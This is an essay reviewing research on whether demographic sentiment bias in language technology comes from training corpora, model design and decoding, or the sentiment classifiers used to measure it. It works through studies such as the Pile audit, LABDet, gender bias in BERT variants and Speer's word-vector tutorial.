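*The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced an 800-gigabyte training corpus of the same name, includes an audit of gender, religion and race. The audit averaged the sentiment of words that occur in the same sentence as a group term. For race, it used phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" alone can refer to colors.

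Average sentiment was negative for every racial group. "Black" had the lowest average, at −0.15, and "Hispanic/Latino" the highest, slightly above "Asian". The words most strongly tied to "black" included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary". *The Pile* suggests that all the averages were negative because the search used phrases like "Asian man", which news articles often use to describe suspects.

Among the religious terms, "Buddhist" had the highest sentiment and "Jew" the lowest, below "Muslim". This need not conflict with the C4 result, which was for "Jewish", because people have long used "Jew" as an insult and "Jewish" much less so. An audit's conclusions about the same group could therefore depend on which word it used. The Pile audit found no significant difference in sentiment by gender, although "military" and "criminal" were more associated with "he", and "little" and "married" with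 "she".

Two years later, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran one audit on nine text corpora, including C4 and the Pile. They scored the sentiment of each whole sentence that contained a demographic term and averaged the results. Sentiment was neutral or weakly positive for most terms. Sentences with "black" were more negative in every corpus, and most terms scored about the same across corpora.

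Only one of the two audits found weak negativity in the Pile. Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since they scored sentences and the earlier audit scored only the most frequent neighboring words. They are probably right, which also means that a claim like "text about this group is negative" tells readers little unless it comes with the method of measurement. Comparisons between groups are safer, because a method that lowers every score equally leaves the order unchanged.

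The lack of variation between corpora counts against part of the data argument. If nearly all large corpora have similar associations, differences in the sentiment of training text are unlikely to explain differences between models, and choosing another web corpus is unlikely to remove a bias. However, the corpora overlap. About half of the unique documents in RedPajama, for example, come from C4. The result is also compatible with all these models having learned a similar bias from largely the same web text.

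### What the scoring tool contributes

"Black" ranks lowest in both audits, which appears to be the firmest finding in this literature. Part of this result may come from the scoring tool.

Elazar and colleagues scored sentences with SpacyTextBlob, which relies on TextBlob. Moro explains in *Counting Feeling* that TextBlob's main method looks up words in a list of 2,918 entries with fixed scores and averages those scores, ignoring word order. "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" therefore both score −0.15.

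The word list that TextBlob uses to score sentiment includes "black". Ethan Reed discovered this when TextBlob rated a celebratory poem by Quincy Troupe the most negative in a collection from the Black Arts Movement. According to his *Poems with Pattern and VADER, Part 1* (Scholars' Lab, 2018), the list has three senses of the word. The racial sense scores 0, "extremely dark" scores −0.4 and the color scores −0.1. TextBlob doesn't distinguish between these senses, so it averages them and gives "black" −0.167. The line "I am a black woman" gets that score even though it contains no negative word.

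Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) report the same behavior in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. TextBlob scored "You're black" −0.1666 and "You're white" 0, while VADER scored both 0.

An audit that runs TextBlob on sentences containing "black" will therefore find some negativity regardless of their content. Nobody seems to have rerun the audit with "black" removed from TextBlob's list, so it is unclear how much of the result would remain. I expect some of it would, because the Pile audit scored the neighboring words with a different list and still ranked "black" last.

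TextBlob may also explain why most scores were so close to neutral. Moro notes that a sentence with no listed words scores exactly 0. A corpus with many such sentences will have averages near zero for every group, so real differences will look small.

The sentiment tools are therefore a problem for the data explanation in general. If a tool's score changes with the name of a group, the tool can make the corpus and the model's output look biased in the same way, and the match will seem to confirm that the model learned its bias from the corpus. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* suggests keeping only the posts on which several tools agree. Another precaution is to hide the group's name from the tool.

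### LABDet: comparing 30 nationalities

Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, hid the name and compared 30 groups instead of two. Their method, LABDet, measures the sentiment that a pretrained model attaches to nationalities. They applied it to English BERT, an older language model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and compared the results with that text.

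1. They wrote more than 3,500 simple training sentences, such as "This experience is making me feel happy", labeled positive or negative. None mentioned a nationality.
2. They froze BERT, so that its internal values could not change, and trained a small classifier to predict the labels from BERT's representation of each sentence.
3. They gave this classifier test sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral", in which only the nationality varied.
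4. They subtracted the score of the same sentence with a blank in place of the nationality. The average difference over all test sentences is the nationality's relative sentiment.
5. Separately, they extracted every sentence in BERT's training text that mentioned one of the nationalities. They replaced the nationality with a blank and had another classifier score the sentence. The average is the nationality's context positivity.

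For a nationality *n* and *m* test sentences, the relative sentiment is

$$r(n)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[s(x_i^{\,n})-s(x_i^{\,\text{blank}})\right]$$

where *s* is the positive sentiment score. The model's bias and the sentiment of its training text should rise and fall together if the data explanation is correct.

Freezing BERT matters because ordinary fine-tuning could add its own bias. Köksal and colleagues mention a restaurant review, "Worst mexican ever!!!!!!", that might teach a classifier that "Mexican" is a negative word. Such problems are common in fine-tuning data. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) found that in one emotion dataset, anger, fear and sadness occurred more often with female terms, and joy more often with male terms. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found no Bengali sentiment dataset free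 of identity bias. Because LABDet's training sentences never mention nationality, any consistent difference between the sentiment scores for "Syrian" and "Brazilian" has to come from BERT.

The correlation between context positivity and relative sentiment was 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows a few of the 30 nationalities.

| Nationality | Context positivity in the training text | Relative sentiment in BERT |
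|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Vietnamese | 0.57 | +0.03 |
| Turk | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Afghan | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| Arab | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| American | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| Brazilian | 0.72 | +0.40 |

This is the best evidence for the data explanation that concerns sentiment directly. A correlation of 0.59 means the tone of the training text accounts for about 35% of the variation in BERT's scores. With 30 nationalities, the 95% uncertainty range runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the relationship could be fairly weak or very strong. There are also large exceptions, such as "Vietnamese" and "Turk", which appear in equally negative sentences even though BERT's scores are close to neutral for one and very negative for the other.

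The result does not seem to depend on the details of the test. Scores from two kinds of small classifier correlated at 0.94 on average, and artificial test sentences gave similar results to real ones in every language except Arabic.

Hiding the nationality partly answers the objection about scoring tools, because the tool that scored the training text could not react to the word "Syrian". But it could still react to "Damascus" or to an Arabic name in the same sentence. The tool was also a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT and was pretrained partly on the same text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. If BERT and RoBERTa had both learned to treat words connected with Syria as negative, their scores would correlate even for sentences that a human reader would call neutral.

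Köksal and colleagues also tested models in five other languages. In one sentence, the Turkish model scored "Turkish" at +0.16 and "Greek" at −0.17, while the Dutch model scored them at −0.40 and +0.40. This fits the idea that models absorb the attitudes of the people who write in each language. But Köksal and colleagues measured the training text only for English, and their explanations for the other languages can fit opposite results. Moroccans are a minority in both the Netherlands and France, yet the researchers attribute their low score in the Dutch model to stigma and their high score in the French model to content Moroccans may have written themselves. Since this account could explain either score, neither is strong evidence for it.

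### Does the text cause the bias?

Köksal and colleagues describe their correlation as "strongly suggesting a causal relationship". The usual objection that correlation does not show cause is weaker here, because a model's internal values are typically random before training and contain no information about Syria. If BERT consistently treats "Syrian" as more negative than "Brazilian", the difference almost certainly comes from the training text in some way, unless it results from accidents of spelling or chance.

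The correlation cannot show which feature of the text is responsible. Negative neighboring words are the obvious candidate, but the frequency of a term may matter as well. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In social media posts from different American metropolitan areas, more negative associations with Black names went with more racial animus among residents, even after controls for the areas' demographics. However, the paper's full title adds that the link holds "only via Name Frequency", meaning that how often the names appeared mattered, and not simply how negatively people wrote around them.

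"Having Beer after Prayer?" leaves a similar gap. Naous and colleagues found that models made more false negatives on sentences with Arab names and dishes. They also trained a simple word-sequence model on each of six Arabic training corpora and tested whether it preferred Arab or Western entities in suitable contexts. This measured how well each corpus fits Arab culture, and they found Wikipedia to be a poor source for building culturally aware models. They did not count how often Arab entities occur with negative words, so their work doesn't show that negative text caused the sentiment errors.

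In a follow-up, two of the same researchers found another way that training text can lead to bias. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, report that models struggle in Arabic with some entities that are very common in the pretraining text, because the same word can have several meanings. The gaps between Arab and Western entities were smaller when they tested the models in English. Their study does not cover sentiment, but it shows that training text can put a group at a disadvantage even when none of the text is hostile.

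One way to get closer to a cause is to see whether a model's bias changes when its training text does. Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, studied a series of models that developers updated every three months with new tweets, from 2020 to 2022. For each period, they found tweets containing words or names associated with a group and calculated

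$$\text{negativity}=100\times\frac{\text{negative tweets}}{\text{positive tweets}+\text{negative tweets}}$$

Sentiment in the tweets only partly matched bias in the models. Negativity towards old people in the tweets rose between December 2021 and March 2022, and so did the models' age bias. For race, the tweets and the models followed different trends. Tweets with Christian terms and tweets with Jewish terms were both mostly negative, while the models tended to prefer sentences that went against religious stereotypes.

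This counts against the data explanation only slightly. Zhou and colleagues measured stereotype preference in the models but sentiment in the tweets, and one can change without the other. Negativity around Black and White names also rose and fell at the same times, so the gap between them may have changed very little, which would give no reason to expect a change in the models. Each update added only a few months of tweets to everything the model had already learned. A single classifier scored all the tweets, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

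A better test would compare models that differ only in their training text, or trace a model's associations back to its training text, which is public for models such as OLMo 2. Both kinds of experiment exist, but most measure something other than sentiment.

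## The case that the model and its training are the source

Two developers who start from the same text can build systems with different sentiment gaps. They may choose different architectures (the internal layout of the network), train on one language or many, split words into pieces differently, or use different rules for picking each output word. According to the model explanation, such choices can create a gap, enlarge it or shift it to another group.

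The model explanation is compatible with the data explanation. The training text could supply the association between "Afghanistan" and war, while the model's design determines how much that association affects a score. A clean test would hold the text constant and change one design or training choice at a time. Because pretraining is expensive, most researchers have instead compared models that others had already released, and those models often differ in their training text too.

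### Seven base models and one set of film reviews

In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) tried to find out whether gender bias enters a sentiment classifier during pretraining or fine-tuning. They used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing.

1. They took seven pretrained models: DistilBERT, and a base and a large version each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.
2. They fine-tuned each model on the reviews in three forms. In the first, the reviews were unchanged. In the second, they deleted the gendered words. In the third, they balanced the words by including every review twice, once with only male words and once with only female words.
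3. They rewrote each test review into a male version and a female version, and subtracted the female version's sentiment score from the male version's.
4. They did all this with three lists of gendered words: 5 pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs that consist largely of family terms, and 341 pairs of all kinds.

Seven models, three treatments and three lists make 63 classifiers. For each one, Jentzsch and Turan calculated the total bias, which is the mean score difference over the *N* test reviews, and the absolute bias, which ignores the sign of each difference:

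$$ \text{absolute}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s(x_i^{M})-s(x_i^{F})\right|$$

The total bias shows which gender the classifier scores more positively overall. The absolute bias shows how much the gendered words change the score in either direction, so opposite differences do not cancel out.

Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a highly significant bias. The male version scored higher in 41 of them and the female version in 16. But the differences were tiny. The largest absolute bias was 0.0172 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 25,000 test reviews, almost any consistent difference is statistically significant.

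The table gives the absolute bias for the longest word list.

| Base model | Reviews unchanged | Gendered words deleted | Gendered words balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0047 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 |
| BERT base | 0.0056 | 0.0060 | 0.0055 |
| BERT large | 0.0082 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0027 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.0044 | 0.0043 | 0.0041 |
| ALBERT base | 0.0089 | 0.0080 | 0.0071 |
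| ALBERT large | 0.0172 | 0.0114 | 0.0101 |

Bias differs much more between pretrained models than between reviews with gendered words left in, deleted or balanced. With unchanged reviews, ALBERT large has almost five times the bias of RoBERTa base, and the large version of each model has more bias than the base version. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that deleting or balancing gendered words had no considerable effect, and that the bias most likely comes from the pretrained models.

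That conclusion fits the absolute bias better than the total bias. RoBERTa base, trained on unchanged reviews, scored the male versions higher by an average of 0.0016 to 0.0020, depending on the word list. After balancing, the average difference was within 0.0002 of zero for all three lists. The classifiers that Jentzsch and Turan list as having no significant bias were also all trained on balanced data. Balancing therefore seems to have removed the overall bias toward men in some models, although the male and female versions of individual reviews still got different scores. However, ALBERT base ended up with a larger total bias on two of the lists, and Jentzsch and Turan point out that balancing also doubled the amount of training data, which may have had separate effects.

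### Does this only move the question back to pretraining?

A base model is a product of its pretraining text as well as its design. Deleting "she" from 25,000 film reviews, for example, cannot undo what BERT learned about the word from Wikipedia. The data explanation therefore also predicts bias that comes from the base models.

The differences between the base models are better evidence for the model explanation. All seven learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so if that text fully determined the bias, they should be about equally biased. BERT and ALBERT are the most useful comparison because their pretraining text was largely the same, yet ALBERT large has about twice the bias of BERT large. RoBERTa's low bias is harder to interpret because RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text as BERT, including news and web pages, and the extra text could be the cause.

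Classifier accuracy is another possible reason for the differences. Less accurate classifiers tended to have more absolute bias, with a correlation of −0.48. A classifier that has learned the task poorly may react more to irrelevant words of every kind, including gendered ones. In that case, some of ALBERT's bias would have little to do with gender.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the model affects the size of a gap. It provides little evidence about where the association between gender and sentiment came from, and the pretraining text remains the most likely source.

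### Pretraining can also reduce a gap

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) found in *Bias Beyond English* that classifiers without any pretraining were more biased than pretrained ones, which we would not expect if biased pretraining text were the main problem.

They translated and adapted Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, with help from native speakers. Each language has between 3,200 and 4,928 counterfactual pairs for gender, and every language except Chinese also has pairs for race or immigrant background. For example, one German pair contrasts "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) with "ihm" (him).

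The classifiers scored each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The bias is the mean difference in score between the privileged and minority groups, so it can range from −4 to 4. For instance, it would be 0.12 if the score dropped by one point in twelve of every hundred pairs and stayed the same in the rest.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the same product reviews. One was a support vector machine, a simple method that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. The other was a BERT model, pretrained on text in the relevant language and then fine-tuned. The support vector machines had more gender and racial bias than the BERT models in every language, although their gender bias was sometimes against men.

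The two kinds of classifier also made different mistakes. The simple German classifier often changed its score from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority. The pretrained one made smaller changes, such as from neutral to negative, and more of its mistakes favoured the minority.

A likely reason is that words for minorities are rare in product reviews. If "Türke" occurs in only a few reviews and most of them happen to be complaints, the simple classifier will give it a strongly negative weight. Pretraining provides many more examples of the word, so a few complaints matter less. The pretraining text may well contain prejudice too, but in this experiment its stabilising effect was larger than the effect of any such prejudice.

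### Transfer between languages

Few languages have as many labelled reviews as English, so developers often pretrain a model on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews and then use it in another language, such as Japanese. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer because the model sees no labelled examples in Japanese.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, used the same tests to compare three systems.

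| System | Pretraining text | Fine-tuning reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | Target language |
| Intermediate | Many languages | Target language |
| Zero-shot | Many languages | English |

The intermediate system separates two possible causes of bias. If it is more biased than the monolingual system, multilingual pretraining is responsible. If the zero-shot system is more biased than the intermediate one, the English reviews are responsible. The researchers trained each system five times and took the majority vote because bias varied a lot with the random starting values.

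The next table compares the zero-shot system with the monolingual one.

| Language | Gender bias | Racial or anti-immigrant bias |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Higher | About the same |
| English | Higher | About the same |
| Chinese | Higher | Not tested |
| German | About the same | Higher |
| Spanish | About the same | Higher |

Cross-lingual transfer increased bias in five of the nine comparisons and clearly reduced it in none. Multilingual pretraining usually caused the change, but the English reviews caused most of it for Chinese gender bias and Spanish anti-immigrant bias. German racial bias increased the most. The intermediate system often gave the most negative score possible to sentences about minorities, and the researchers could not explain why. Fine-tuning on English reviews instead of German ones made this less severe.

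Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted that training one model on several languages would raise gender bias in English, Japanese and Chinese and lower it in German and Spanish. German and Spanish mark gender in their grammar much more than the other three do, so a model that learns all of these languages together might carry gender information into those that rarely mark it. The averages moved in the predicted directions, though the fall in German and Spanish was slight. This would be a real effect of how the model was trained, since it could happen even if no sentence in the Japanese text were biased.

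However, the comparison doesn't hold the training text constant. A multilingual model was trained on text that a Japanese model was not, and that text may have introduced some prejudice. The zero-shot system was also fine-tuned on more than ten times as many reviews as the others.

Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, controlled the pretraining more carefully by pretraining their own BERT models on Wikipedia. They trained some models on one language (English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese or Hebrew) and others on all five, and they gave one of the multilingual models no more text in total than a monolingual one. They then fine-tuned each model on reviews in a single language. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on bias. But when they kept the pretraining fixed and fine-tuned on reviews in all five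 languages, bias was likely to increase.

Both studies found that multilingual training can increase bias, but they disagree about the stage at which it does. Levy and colleagues' result on pretraining deserves more weight because they controlled the text, whereas the other study used models that were already public. But Levy and colleagues used only five languages, compared with roughly one hundred in the public multilingual BERT, so they could have missed an effect that needs many languages.

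Levy and colleagues also compared two public multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, after fine-tuning them on the same reviews. For each template, they calculated the standard deviation of the positive score across groups, then averaged the results over templates. The table shows these averages for English sentences about women.

| Attribute | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.027 | 0.090 |
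| Religion | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Nationality | 0.041 | 0.006 |

XLM-R's scores varied three times as much by race as mBERT's, but mBERT's varied about seven times as much as XLM-R's by religion and nationality, so neither model is simply more biased than the other. Both models were fine-tuned on the same reviews, so the reviews cannot explain the reversal. The pretraining text still could, because mBERT learned from Wikipedia and XLM-R from web pages.

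### Tokenisation and words with several senses

Before a language model can process text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most tokenisers split words according to their frequency, so a common word becomes a single token and a rare one becomes several. The developers choose how many tokens the vocabulary contains, and a larger vocabulary allows more words to be single tokens.

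Arab names, including place names, can cause trouble for a model when they are also ordinary Arabic words. For example, the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped". In Arabic text, the model gets the same token or tokens for both meanings and has to use the context to tell them apart. "Lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic, and neither word is ambiguous in English.

Naous and Xu tested the effect of such ambiguity with CAMeL-2, an Arabic and English benchmark of 58,086 entities and 367 contexts. They asked larger models to extract the entity from a passage and fine-tuned smaller models to find names in a sentence. Neither task involves sentiment. The table gives the results for place names, as accuracy for the Llama model and F1 for XLM-R.

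| Model and language | Arab places | Western places | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, Arabic | 80.7 | 95.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, English | 98.6 | 99.9 | 1.3 |
| XLM-R large, Arabic | 64.1 | 91.3 | 27.3 |
| XLM-R large, English | 89.5 | 95.7 | 6.2 |

Llama found almost all of the Arab places when the passage was in English. The English passages are translations of the Arabic ones, so a lack of information about Arab places does not by itself explain the models' results in Arabic.

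Further results suggest that ambiguity and tokenisation are causes. Among the Arab place names most frequent in a large web corpus, models with about 70 billion parameters got close to 90% right when the name had no other meaning, but barely 70% when it did.

Second, models did worse on entities whose names are also common in other languages written in Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, looks like the Farsi word for "weight". A model trained on both languages has to distinguish the two.

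Third, the models did worst on place names that their tokenisers represent as a single token, especially when that token had several meanings. They did better on names split into more pieces. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did better on single-token names than models with very large Arabic vocabularies. ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has a vocabulary of about 93,000 tokens, showed the problem most clearly.

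This is good evidence that ambiguity contributes to the gap between cultures, but the role of tokenisation itself is less certain. The models with large and medium vocabularies differ in other ways, and Naous and Xu did not retrain one model with two different tokenisers. Ambiguity is also a property of Arabic, although developers can make it easier or harder for the model to handle.

How much any of this affects sentiment is unknown. A model that reads a dish's name as "flipped" might misjudge a review of it, which could explain some of the errors on Arab entities in the earlier CAMeL sentiment test. But nobody has checked whether those errors occur mostly on ambiguous words, and Naous and Xu leave the causes of sentiment associations to future work.

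### Decoding

When a language model writes, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The decoding method is the rule for choosing one of them. Three methods are common:

- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and picks one at random according to their probabilities.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
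- Temperature changes the probabilities before the choice. If *v* is the model's raw score for a token and *T* is the temperature, then

$$P_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable. Suppose a model continues "The man worked as a" with one of four words.

| Next word | No change | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
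| teacher | 50% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 68.5% |
| driver | 30% | 37.5% | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| guard | 15% | 0% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| thief | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Suppose the probabilities of "teacher" and "thief" are swapped for a second group. If decoding leaves the probabilities unchanged, "thief" is 45 percentage points more likely for the second group than for the first. At a temperature of 0.5, the difference is 68 points. The model and its training text are the same in both cases, so decoding alone has widened the gap.

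Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, tested many decoding settings on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They generated 100 texts per prompt at each setting, then scored sentiment with VADER and regard with a trained classifier. Settings that made the text more diverse also made it more negative. The correlation between diversity and the share of negative texts was above 0.83 on one set of prompts and above 0.90 on the other.

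More diverse text was more negative for every group, but the increase was largest for the groups that had been described least negatively. The figures below are percentages of texts with negative regard.

| Model and setting | Group | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rising temperature | Female | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| | Male | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-Neo, rising *p* | Christian | 14.2 | 34.9 |
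| | Atheist | 37.6 | 45.5 |

The gap between men and women fell from 11.0 to 4.8 points, and the gap between atheists and Christians fell from 23.4 to 10.6. The model became fairer by a measure that counts only differences between groups, but it did so by writing more negative text about every group.

In some cases the favoured group changed. In GPT-2, openings about Christians scored better than openings about Muslims until *p* reached about 0.65, after which the order reversed. In GPT-Neo, the order of Black and White people reversed at a *k* of about 250. Two teams using different settings could therefore report opposite biases in the same model. Many of the papers that Dhamala and colleagues reviewed for the decoding study did not report their settings or did not explain them.

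Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, came to a different conclusion about temperature. They tested six models, including three versions of GPT-3, on openings about Black and White people. Higher temperatures usually went with less negative sentiment and less toxicity, and changing *k* made no consistent difference. They suggest that at low temperatures a model keeps producing the negative words most strongly associated with a group, and that a higher temperature allows more neutral ones.

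The two studies' results may differ because they defined negative text differently. Dhamala and colleagues looked at single sentences and used a fairly low threshold on VADER's overall score. Das and Balke used longer texts and counted a text as negative only if VADER's separate negativity score was at least 0.5, which requires a very high proportion of negative language. A low temperature often makes a model repeat itself, and a text that repeats one insult could easily pass that threshold. Diverse sampling may therefore produce more texts that are mildly negative but fewer that are extremely negative. Neither study tested this, and some of Das and Balke's own correlations went the other way.

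Studies of other kinds of bias give mixed results on the effect of temperature. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias in all four models it tested. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), a higher temperature reduced bias in standard models but had little effect on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali culture, reports that models' average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature increased from 0 to 1. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found mostly noise. The safest conclusion is that decoding can change a gap considerably, but whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on the model, the group and the measure.

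### A sampler that reverses the model's own preference

The clearest evidence on decoding comes from diffusion language models, though it concerns gender representation rather than sentiment. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order set by the sampler rather than from left to right.

In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied short stories about people in 60 occupations written by LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in blanks. They first measured the probability LLaDA gave to a female or male protagonist before it had filled in any blanks. For a story about a manager, the probability of a woman was 66%, but with the default sampler, only 21% of the stories had a female manager.

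At each step, the sampler proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability. If the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, the sampler proposes "she" less often and is also less likely to keep it. Che and colleagues estimate that this can reduce a 40% option to 22%.

That would only exaggerate the majority, which for managers was female, so it can't explain the reversal. The second effect can explain it, because the sampler first fills in the blanks it is most confident about, and these early words tend to suit a male character. By the time it reaches the first pronoun, the context often favours "he". Filling in more words per step makes the effect stronger. In stories where the model had no clear preference, 55% of protagonists were male with one word per step and 80% with four.

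The model, its training text and the prompts stayed the same throughout, so this experiment isolates the effect of one choice, which most of the others do not. It also shows the limits of the model explanation. Before any sampling, LLaDA's preferences already had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of women in each occupation, and it presumably learned those preferences from text. Most chatbots write from left to right, so this problem cannot affect them.

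### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers who suspect the model often examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. To probe the model, they train a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the activations alone, such as the nationality of the person in a sentence. If the small classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. LABDet, the method that measured BERT's sentiment towards 30 nationalities, is a probe of this kind.

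*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows why a model that represents a group's identity doesn't necessarily act on it. The study is about opinions in surveys, not sentiment, and focuses mainly on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

Robbani measured how much survey answers differed between each pair of 169 groups of Americans, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. He then gave the model a description of each group and measured how much its activations differed for each pair. If the model represents the groups accurately, pairs that disagree more in the survey should also have more different activations.

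At certain places in the model, the correlation with the survey reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, after a correction for having searched more than a thousand places. One component, with only 128 numbers, matched the survey significantly for all six kinds of group in the study.

The model's answers hardly reflected this map. When Robbani replaced the respondent's whole description, the predicted answers moved towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, while the total prediction error was about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points in the survey, but the model's prediction changed by 1.7 points.

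Robbani also used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, to test whether the answers depended on the map. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the map was among the least accurate. For age and party, where the map was most accurate, no effect survived correction for the number of tests. The map's accuracy for a group therefore did not indicate whether the model used it.

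The patching result may not generalise far, because it covers one model and only 12 pairs of groups for each kind, so it could have missed weaker effects. The answers are also probabilities for the letters of a multiple-choice question, and the same model might reflect identity more in free text. In sentiment tests, the name-swapping studies have already shown that changing the country or politician can change a model's label, so those models do use something about the name.

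The study does limit what a probe can prove about sentiment. LABDet's lower score for "Syrian" than for "Brazilian" means BERT represents the two words differently. Another system built on BERT may or may not use that difference, so finding out whether it would treat Syrians worse requires testing its own output on counterfactual pairs.

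## The case that the sentiment classifier is the source

According to the classifier explanation, the sentiment classifier responds to the demographic term itself, so it gives different scores even to texts that differ only in that term.

A simple way to picture this is to treat each score as the real tone of the text, *t*, plus an amount *b* that depends on which group the text names. The measured gap between texts about groups A and B is then

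$$\text{measured gap}=(t_A-t_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

If the classifier takes 0.10 off the score of any text that contains "Afghan", it will score stories about Afghan people 0.10 lower than equally warm stories about French people. If the stories about Afghans were slightly warmer, the same classifier could hide the difference.

In real classifiers, a word can change one score a lot and another hardly at all. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) changed country names in real sentences instead of templates and ran widely used tweet classifiers on the results. Certain names changed predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%, and predictions of hate speech by up to 23%. These are the largest effects, so most will have been smaller.

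### How an ordinary classifier comes to score names

Robyn Speer showed how easily this happens in 2017, in the ConceptNet tutorial that scored the sentences about Emily and Shaniqua. Speer made the most conventional choice at every step:

1. Speer downloaded GloVe, a collection of word embeddings (also called word vectors) that gives each word 300 numbers. GloVe's vectors came from 42 billion tokens of web text.
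2. Speer took a published list of positive and negative words.
3. Speer trained a simple classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word was positive or negative. It was right about 95% of the listed words that Speer had held back for testing.
4. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words.

The score of a single word *w* is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive:

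$$s(w)=\ln\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid w)}{P(\text{negative}\mid w)}$$

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| This example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| Meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

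The list of sentiment words has no entry for "Mexican" or "Shaniqua", so the classifier computes their scores from their vectors. Averaging the word scores in each sentence also makes the effect look smaller than it is. The Emily and Shaniqua sentences differ by 2.7 points, but each has four words and only the name changes, so the names differ by about 10.8 points, roughly the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

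To check that these were not just unlucky examples, Speer scored 153 first names in four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. A name's group accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores. Speer then repeated the process with two other collections of word vectors and compared the results by F-value, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, so a lower value means less bias.

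| Word vectors | Accuracy on held-back words | F-value |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, adjusted to reduce prejudice | 97.5% | 3.8 |

The vectors from news articles were slightly worse than those from the open web. Numberbatch, Speer's own project, greatly reduced the differences between groups but did not eliminate them. Its accuracy was also the highest, and Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness here. However, the three accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because each collection lacks some of the listed words, so the test words vary.

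This demonstration could also support the data explanation, since the vectors came from text and only the vectors changed. Speer's classifier is probably biased because of its training text. But when a researcher uses the classifier to score a chatbot's stories, the vectors are part of the measuring instrument, and the chatbot had no part in making them. Any gap they add to the scores therefore comes from the classifier, even if the bias originated in the training text.

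### The competition systems of 2018

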